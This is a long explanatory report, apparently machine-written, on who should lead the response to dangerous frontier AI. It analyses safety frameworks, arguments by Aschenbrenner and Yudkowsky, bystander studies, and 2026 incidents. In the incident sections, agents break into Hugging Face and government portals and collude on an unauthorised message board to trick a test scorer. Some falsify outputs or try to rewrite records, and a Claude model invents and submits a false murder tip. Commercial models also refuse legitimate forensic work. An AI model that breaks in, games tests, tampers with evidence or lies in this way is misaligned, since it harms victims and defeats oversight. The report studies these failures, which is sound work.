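# Who should lead the response to dangerous AI development: government agencies or private institutions?

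## What would leading the response to dangerous AI involve, and who could do it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current ones write software, answer expert questions in science and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, called "developers" here, train these models. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some people who expect these models to become dangerous soon also say that no competent team will step in when they do. Testing that claim requires knowing what stepping in would involve and who could do it.

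Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without having to train it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are the main source of evidence about danger, but they have become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a more serious situation, in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. The wider definition is more useful here because a response has to start well before that point.

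### A model its own maker rated "Critical"

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026 as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is a safety framework, the industry's term for a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model during development, regardless of plans for release.

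A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many well-defended real-world critical systems, without human intervention. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's own tests gave fairly concrete evidence that Astra could attack software. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts,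 it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

Astra is no longer the only model with this rating. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted security researchers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Zvi's *AI #195* lists a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, among that month's releases.

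### Four dangers

The most familiar danger is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Misuse is hard to prevent because defenders use the same skills. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. A safeguard that blocks every request about software flaws would have blocked that work too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI at first restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might sometimes stop legitimate tasks.

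Theft is worse in one respect, because the developer no longer controls the stolen copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that when developers publish a model's weights, the risks spread irreversibly across borders and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The same would be true of a stolen copy, but only the thief would benefit. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions that the precautions for Astra include encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

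A model can also act without authority when no malicious person is involved. OpenAI treats this as a separate pathway to harm, both inside the company and after release. In July 2026, its own agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then designed tests with bait to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. That is a real improvement, but a score of zero is weaker evidence of safety if models can tell when they are being tested.

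Competition can also push developers to keep cutting safety precautions, each for fear of the others, until no time remains for safety work. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks time is already short. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI takes over AI research. He argues for slowing down now, until developers and governments have the security and rules they need to slow down later, when it would matter most. Speaking for himself and not for the foundation, he judges, without a measurement to rely on, that building up AI as hastily as possible would carry something like a 50% chance of AI takeover.

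In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led group of institutions and companies sets different priorities from Christiano's. It ranks crime, false information and damage to critical systems as the most pressing concerns because, it says, these harms are already happening. It considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood. A response focused on frequent, fast-spreading harms needs to emphasize quick containment, while one focused on a rare, irreversible harm needs to emphasize testing and limits before anyone deploys the model.

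### Seven stages of a response

Responding to dangerous AI covers jobs that have little in common, from noticing at three in the morning that an agent has left its test environment to fining a company two years later, so it helps to split the work into seven stages and consider what each demands. The time spans in the table are rough.

| Stage | The job | Access | Expertise | Speed | Legal power |
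|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice a dangerous ability or an incident | The model and records of its actions | Testing and monitoring AI | Continuous | None for the developer; a right of access for outsiders |
| Judge | Work out how serious it is | Full test results, including tests with safeguards off | AI plus the field at risk, such as cybersecurity or biology | Hours in an incident, weeks before a release | Little |
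| Decide | Continue, restrict, pause or withdraw | The judgement and its uncertainties | Weighing public risk against benefit | Hours to weeks | Ownership, for one's own model; a statute, to bind anyone else |
| Contain | Shut down, isolate, cut off users, repair victims' systems | Control of the computers and accounts | Security engineering | Minutes to hours | None on one's own systems; consent or a court order on other people's |
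| Inform | Tell victims, other developers, government and the public | The facts as they emerge | Knowing which details help defenders and which help attackers | Hours for victims, days for the rest | A duty to report, and protection for secrets |
| Investigate | Establish what happened and why | Preserved records, staff, the model itself | Forensics and AI | Weeks or months, but someone must secure the evidence at once | Power to compel documents and testimony |
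| Sanction | Penalise, compensate, forbid a repeat | The investigators' findings | Law | Months or years | A statute and a court |

The early stages require access and speed, which whoever runs the computers has, while the late stages require legal power, which companies do not have. The "Decide" stage is hard because it requires access, speed and legal power whenever the developer would rather continue.

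In practice the stages overlap and sometimes happen in a different order. An engineer who sees an attack in progress, for example, will cut the connection before judging how severe it is. Containment also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed test environments during research, close monitoring once the company's own staff use a model, and protections against misuse and the model's own misconduct after release. None of these measures can contain a stolen copy, so developers have to prevent the theft itself.

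Astra went through five of the seven stages within a month. OpenAI's evaluations detected the jump in ability in early August. On August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and it said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, it judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, added monitors that halt suspicious activity, and then decided that the remaining risk was low enough. The other two stages, investigation and sanction, did not arise because the concern was Astra's ability, not any harm it had caused. Outsiders helped with the testing, but OpenAI made each decision.

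Many countries have hardly organised the informing stage. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### The candidates

Developers hold the models, the computers and the records, so some of the work falls to them by default.

The relevant government agencies include testing bodies, regulators, prosecutors and intelligence services. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models. CAISI has since been given a new name that includes "Super Intelligence", but it remains in the Commerce Department (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). The US government is still deciding how to divide the work. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced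 in October 2026, has 120 days to recommend a federal role, reportedly including how the government should respond to incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

Independent evaluators and auditors are private bodies that test models, check companies' controls or investigate incidents but don't build frontier models. The best-known evaluator is METR, an American research organisation. Demand for auditors is about to grow. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that six technology companies promised outside audits under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 and have since committed to hiring the auditors by the end of 2026.

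Legislatures and courts write the duties that bind everyone else and apply them to particular cases. They do this slowly, partly on purpose.

The most far-reaching option is a state-run project, in which the government would build frontier AI itself or take over the companies that build it.

### Three tests of trust

When someone says that a company or an agency "can be trusted" with a dangerous model, they may be referring to its competence, its incentives or its authority. Competence means having the access, skills and speed that the stage requires. Incentives concern whether the institution gains from doing the job well or from doing it badly and quietly. Authority covers both whether the institution may bind others and who can overrule or remove it when it goes wrong.

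An AI developer is usually the most competent party to respond to dangerous AI, but it may be much harder to trust. The World Internet Conference accepts that companies have the most direct knowledge of how they build, test and release their models, but adds that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether the safeguards are really in place. It proposes dividing responsibilities according to each party's actual control, information and ability to respond. This rule accounts well for competence but not fully for trust, because the party with the most control is a company with a product to sell.

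AI companies have mixed incentives. OpenAI set the Critical threshold, ran the evaluation and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released Astra two days after announcing the designation. OpenAI had some reason for caution, since a disaster would hurt it badly, and it had accepted weeks of delay. But most of the harm would fall on other people, while the revenue from a release goes to the company. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", which Kornbluh quotes as a sign of impunity. Such filings list risks to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic intends, though it is better evidence that its lawyers consider the situation possible.

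The developer does worst on authority. Under OpenAI's framework, an advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. No voter, court or regulator has a part in this process. OpenAI can hold back its own model but cannot make a rival wait, which weakens its reasons for waiting. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that all developers would commit to not crossing until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign of another developer agreeing.

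The other candidates have different weaknesses. A government agency may have legal authority but lack the engineers or the access to understand what it is looking at. Its incentives need checking too. The US Justice Department has set up a task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement concerning AI and to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Those aims can conflict in a single case.

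An independent evaluator may be as skilled as the developer's own staff and have no product to protect. But it sees only what the developer lets it see, and it cannot order anyone to act. An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to report favorably. Courts can bind any company within their jurisdiction, and higher courts can correct their mistakes, but they know little about AI and generally act only after harm has occurred.

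A state-run project would easily pass the first half of the authority test, and with the right staff it might also be competent enough. It would have difficulty with the other half, because a government that builds the model and also rules on its safety is in the position OpenAI was in that September, except that its rulings have the force of law and it can keep them secret whenever it claims a military need.

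## Why do some people say that no competent team will step in?

None of these candidates looks much like a rescue team, and some people close to the industry doubt that one exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says his scariest realisation was that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". He wrote this in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that when things get serious, there are usually just a few people behind the scenes, desperately trying to keep things from falling apart, rather than the heroic scientists, very competent soldiers and calm leaders that children imagine. He guessed that a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming, and thought he probably knew, directly or through one acquaintance, everyone who could plausibly run a national AI project.

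Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in, although the line, taken alone, sounds like a prediction that it won't. In *IV. The Project*, the essay just before, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He favours such a project, mainly because he doubts that start-ups can keep out spies or should command something so powerful. But he also expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he thinks it was with Covid-19 and the atomic bomb. He is complaining about who is available to handle the problem until then, and how competent they are.

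### Four different claims

"Nobody competent is coming" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | No outside institution does anything about a dangerous model | One clear case of an outside body testing, restricting or stopping a model |
| They act too late | Help comes when nobody can undo the harm any more | Cases where outsiders acted early enough to change the outcome |
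| They act but are not up to it | The responders arrive in time and get it wrong | Realistic exercises or real incidents in which they understood the problem and their measures worked |
| Those who act are few and ordinary | A small circle with no special gifts does the work | A large pool of trained people who could replace that circle |

The claim that nobody acts is the easiest to refute, because government institutes in Britain and America already test frontier models, and outsiders helped to test Astra. The claim that only a few ordinary people will act could be true without being alarming, since an incident may need only four engineers who know which machines to switch off. A small team is a problem when its members are wrong and nobody else knows enough to notice. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether people will act in time and whether they will be competent.

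### Waiting for an alarm

The best-known argument for expecting a late response is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worried about AI for longer than almost anyone. He starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

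Yudkowsky explains that each student wanted to avoid looking panicky, so each acted calm and was reassured by the others' apparent calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. The alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

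He then argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further from the work know even less. Each impressive result in AI can also have a less impressive explanation. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than it had seemed.

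Some leading researchers said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with current tools, or once their own work stopped feeling hard. Both signs would come very late, if they came at all. Meanwhile, putting things off becomes a habit. Yudkowsky noticed that MIRI donors who planned to give "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later.

His prediction of continued disagreement has held up fairly well. Paul Christiano and the World Internet Conference's group, for example, still set very different priorities. Despite this, governments set up testing institutes without waiting for an agreed sign.

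This fits the reply to Yudkowsky by Katja Grace, an AI researcher who studies forecasting. Grace (2021) doubts that even real fire alarms work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stay put even when an alarm rings. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where customers had been strangely unwilling to leave, although Grace allows that the alarm may have come too late. She thinks societies usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process isn't obviously good enough for AI.

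Grace also suggests that an alarm helps by giving people something to cite besides their own judgement. The thresholds in safety frameworks partly serve this purpose. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to delay Astra could cite a rule written before the model existed, although the decision was still the company's.

Much of the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky is about how fast the danger will develop. Slowly growing concern may be enough if the danger builds over years, but it won't be if the danger goes from disputed to irreversible within weeks.

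Yudkowsky has a separate argument about competence, which he calls the "law of continued failure". He says an institution bad enough to miss an obvious danger won't suddenly become good after the next warning. For example, a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords won't fix the problem sensibly after someone reveals a hundred million of them.

This is hard to reconcile with the smoke-filled room experiment. The students who sat there coughing were capable of leaving. Most students who were alone went for help, and Yudkowsky thinks an alarm makes it easy for everyone to go. A clear enough shock will make governments act if they are like those students, but it won't help much if the law of continued failure is right. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that leaving a room takes no skill, whereas handling a dangerous AI system takes a great deal. But then the experiment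 supports only the claim that governments will act late. Aschenbrenner's forecast combines the two views, since he expects the government to mobilise dramatically but clumsily.

### Somebody else's job

Institutions can also fail when their members know what should be done. In *Inadequate equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky tries to predict where this happens. He borrows the economic idea that easy profits on the stock market rarely last, because thousands of traders are looking for them. Nobody hunts in the same way for cheap opportunities to save lives, so these can go unused.

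His toy example has researchers who want citations and funders who want prestige. Nobody takes on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. Adding a few selfless researchers doesn't help, because they can't find funders, and a few selfless funders would have the same trouble finding researchers. One well-placed person can often fix a single fault in a system, but two faults that keep each other in place are much harder to fix. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that many experts may know a critic is right and still be unable to act on it.

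AI has problems of this kind. A developer that wants to wait fears that a rival will go ahead. An official who wants to make both wait needs a law and engineers who can tell whether the companies are obeying it, and either one achieves little without the other.

The theory makes it too easy for outsiders to conclude that an institution is failing. Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. He was confident that he knew better than its economists. A forum post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that he got this example wrong in a way that undermines a key point of the book. If the post is right, his reasoning about incentives could still hold, but there would be reason to distrust quick diagnoses, including the one that no government can deal with AI.

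Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw partly on their own conversations in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that policymakers in Washington often tell them the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They also cite Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but argued that humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew. They conclude that nearly everyone in power imagines somebody else will solve the problem.

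These are anecdotes from two people with a strong view, and they date from the summer of 2025. The US government has taken steps since then, at least on paper. But the pattern they describe is easy to check by asking each company and agency which of the seven stages it would handle in an emergency, then seeing which stages nobody claims.

### What the bystander experiments found

Psychologists have studied this kind of buck-passing since the 1960s. In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and that none of them had called the police. There were probably far fewer witnesses, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *Will someone help?*, but the story prompted this research.

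*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether the presence of other witnesses makes people less likely to help. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked with other students over an intercom about the troubles of college life. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many others the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and get help.

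| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Got help before the seizure ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, every student who believed they were the only witness to a seizure eventually reported it, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. They argue that responsibility and blame spread across the group, and that each person can assume somebody else is already helping. The students who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

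The results look different from the victim's side, because five bystanders are five chances of help. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the table's figures, this is about 85% for every group size by the end of the seizure. After 45 seconds, however, a single bystander had helped about half the time, while the formula gives a zero chance of help from five bystanders. The experiment is therefore better evidence that crowds are slow to help than that they don't help. The formula assumes that bystanders don't influence one another, which was true over the intercom but is rarely true elsewhere.

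Evidence from security cameras is more encouraging. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in to help in nine out of ten. Usually three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* points out that the cameras covered inner-city areas full of bars and nightclubs, so some of the bystanders may have been drunk. The study does not contradict the laboratory result, because it measured whether anyone helped, whereas Darley and Latané mainly measured what each person did.

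Neither study applies easily to institutions. A street fight is visible and most people know roughly what to do about it, whereas the danger from an AI model is often as ambiguous as the smoke. A developer may also lose a great deal of money by stopping, while bystanders gain nothing from letting a fight continue. But institutions can talk to each other for months, which Darley and Latané's participants could not do, and a law can make one of them responsible for responding. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites research showing that bystanders are better at calming a conflict when there are more of them and they coordinate. This is mildly encouraging for agencies and companies that agree in advance who does what.

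The studies also provide little evidence about competence. In the seizure experiment, participants helped by walking down the corridor to tell an assistant, who then dealt with it. With AI, people disagree about whether there is anyone who could deal with the problem. Even willing bystanders can lack the power to help. In the case analysed in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, onlookers pleaded with the police officers and filmed them, but had no authority to make them stop.

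### Teams that nobody can see

An able team might also exist without outsiders knowing. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky thinks outsiders would quite likely see little sign of a secret AGI project until it succeeded. If so, the lack of a visible team is only weak evidence that none exists. Aschenbrenner's contacts were mostly in San Francisco, and a planning group inside an intelligence agency would have had no reason to tell them about its work.

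Only some of the work can be done in secret, though. A hidden team could study captured models or plan how to shut down a data centre, but it could not run a public reporting system or give hundreds of companies a number to call. Anyone who says the government must have a secret plan should also explain how it would reach the engineers who have to carry it out.

Some of the people who say this also have an interest in being believed. If only a few hundred people understand the situation, and Aschenbrenner knows most of those who matter, then his readers have good reason to listen to him and his friends. He mentions in passing that he had made a large leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas. Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who share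 his worry. These interests don't make them wrong, and an official who assures the public that everything is under control has interests too. But a person's claim to know everyone who could run the response deserves less weight than a fact that others can check.

*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the more serious complaint that his story may help bring about the dangerous world it describes. If officials see AI mainly as a contest between nations, they may focus on winning it and neglect the slower, duller work of preparing to respond to dangerous AI.

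## Who dealt with the AI incidents of 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 tested the claim that nobody competent will step in. AI agents entered systems or used websites without permission, and somebody had to notice, stop them, tell the people affected and work out what had happened. In most cases the agents were being evaluated at the time. No criminal had picked the targets, and whoever was running the evaluation could switch the agents off after realising what the agents were doing. These were fairly easy cases, so anyone who handled them badly would probably do worse against a thief or a spy.

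### The attack on Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, through the AI models it uses to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

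Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered this work. Hugging Face wanted AI models to read through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers and first tried leading commercial models. They refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises other defenders to have their own model ready before an incident. A hospital or town council, unlike an AI company such as Hugging Face, would have had neither the computers nor the staff to do this.

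OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune (2026), but it had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and agents accessing the internet, both without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue.

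The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity took an internal service offline. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, repaired the service and let the cybersecurity tests resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Another alert, on 19 July, led to a wider investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

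OpenAI had the necessary access and expertise, and its staff had identified the agents as the source of the trouble two weeks before the break-in. But they misjudged how serious it was, and what one team knew did not reach the people who needed it. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face, the victim, also contained the attack faster than OpenAI, the developer. It had shut the agents out by 13 July, but they carried on inside OpenAI's own network for six more days. By the end they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company with a live website treats any intruder as an emergency, whereas OpenAI had asked its agents to attack software, so some of what they did probably looked like a normal test. But the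 difficulty of telling the two apart is a reason to watch such tests more closely than others.

OpenAI disclosed the connection only a day after making it. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky. The episode doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would have disclosed an intrusion that nobody else had noticed.

### How long the news took

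In the other cases, the people affected or the public usually waited much longer. The table measures each delay from the start of the incident. Where a date specifies only the month, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Incident | Date | Who ran the agents | Who found out, and when | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI | The public, from Hugging Face, on 16 July | 5 |
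| The same break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face, from OpenAI, on 21 July (whose agents they were) | 10 |
| Entry to the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 |
| Breaches of three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic | The public, from Anthropic, on 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Breach during a test | May 2026 | Google | The public, through Google's confirmation in September | 93–152 |
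| Unsanctioned actions on the internet | 25–28 July 2026 | UK AISI | A government body ran the test | Does not apply |
| False tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | Philadelphia police, on 7 October | 81 |
| One visa application | May 2026 | Anthropic | The US State Department, on 8 October | 130–160 |
| Nineteen visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 (reports conflict) | Anthropic | The US State Department, on 8 October | 403–433 or 38–68 |

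Agents entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* attributes break-ins at Australian and US government websites to OpenAI's models. By the time the Australian government received a report, OpenAI had been investigating its agents for over seven weeks and had published its main findings on Hugging Face 15 days earlier.

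The 84-day total doesn't show how long OpenAI took to find the intrusion and how long it then waited to tell the victim. Taking months to discover what its agents did would mean its monitoring was poor, while waiting weeks after the discovery would mean it had a problem with honesty, or at least with priorities.

For the false murder tip, the time taken to discover the incident can be separated from the time taken to report it. During a test on 18 July, one of Anthropic's Claude models came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model invented a claim that someone matching a description had been near the scene, and submitted it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to discover the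 tip, because it wasn't looking, and another nine to report it. Nine days is still slow, since telling the police that a murder tip is false takes one phone call. The tip did no harm because the website's spam filter caught it before any detective saw it.

The visa applications became public in the same week. A State Department official said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 of them through the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any system. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. If the earlier date is right, the evidence was in Anthropic's records for more than a year before the applications became public.

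Anthropic found most of these minor cases by going back through transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests. It started in July with cybersecurity tests and later extended the review to a much wider range of situations in which Claude could have reached the internet. In one of the minor cases, a model could not get a practice version of a government form to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

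The timing suggests that publicity about one incident led other companies to look for their own, or at least admit to them. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also said within weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Google confirmed its own case in September. Without Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, some of these incidents might have emerged later or not at all.

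### A government test with the same problem

UK AISI had a similar incident. In a test from 25 to 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The danger was already publicly known, because OpenAI had announced four days before the test started that its own agents had escaped from a test.

This weakens the case for moving dangerous tests from companies to governments. UK AISI has no product to sell and employs specialists in this kind of work, yet the agents under its supervision still did things it had not authorized. Keeping capable agents inside a test environment currently seems hard for everyone. Government officials are also in an awkward position when their own test goes wrong, because they have to explain an incident that they would normally ask a company to explain.

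Governments were the affected party in three of the other cases, and they don't appear to have been monitoring closely in any of them. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications and the Philadelphia police about the tip, and the Australian government received its report nearly three months after the intrusion. It would be harsh to blame the State Department for missing 20 incomplete forms on a public website. The Medicare portal case is more worrying because an agent got into a government system.

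### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack itself, with help from advisers including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, and published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, published a 91-page analysis. Three of their people had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the analysis's opening, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

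Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most often, they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an internal research model accounted for most of the rest.

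A government forensic team could not easily have done this useful work, because it required people who know how to read a model's reasoning. The investigators also found that the agents had interfered with the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that an agent had deliberately falsified, although all the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. Some agents tried to rewrite records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no sign that any had changed the original transcripts. An investigation that starts weeks after an incident depends on records that the agents may have been able to access, so someone has to secure copies early.

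The investigation's terms left out the questions most relevant to OpenAI's own conduct. Under its agreement with OpenAI, the outside team examined how the agents behaved, but not the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. Nearly all its data came from 7 to 13 July, and the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The team took no payment. It said that, apart from exceptions it listed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

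The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is fairly believable, because the company had little reason to invent something so embarrassing, but OpenAI might have left out something worse. The explanation for the agents' behavior also relies on OpenAI. The company found that in at least one training run, agents had received rewards after getting around broken or missing tools in unintended ways. If training caused much of the trouble, the outside team spent its six days examining the effects and had little opportunity to study the cause.

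METR has since asked companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, The Decoder reports. Those researchers could run the models involved and analyse the data used to train them. This access would at least let someone outside the company check its explanation, though whether METR itself is independent is a separate question.

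### What it cost the companies

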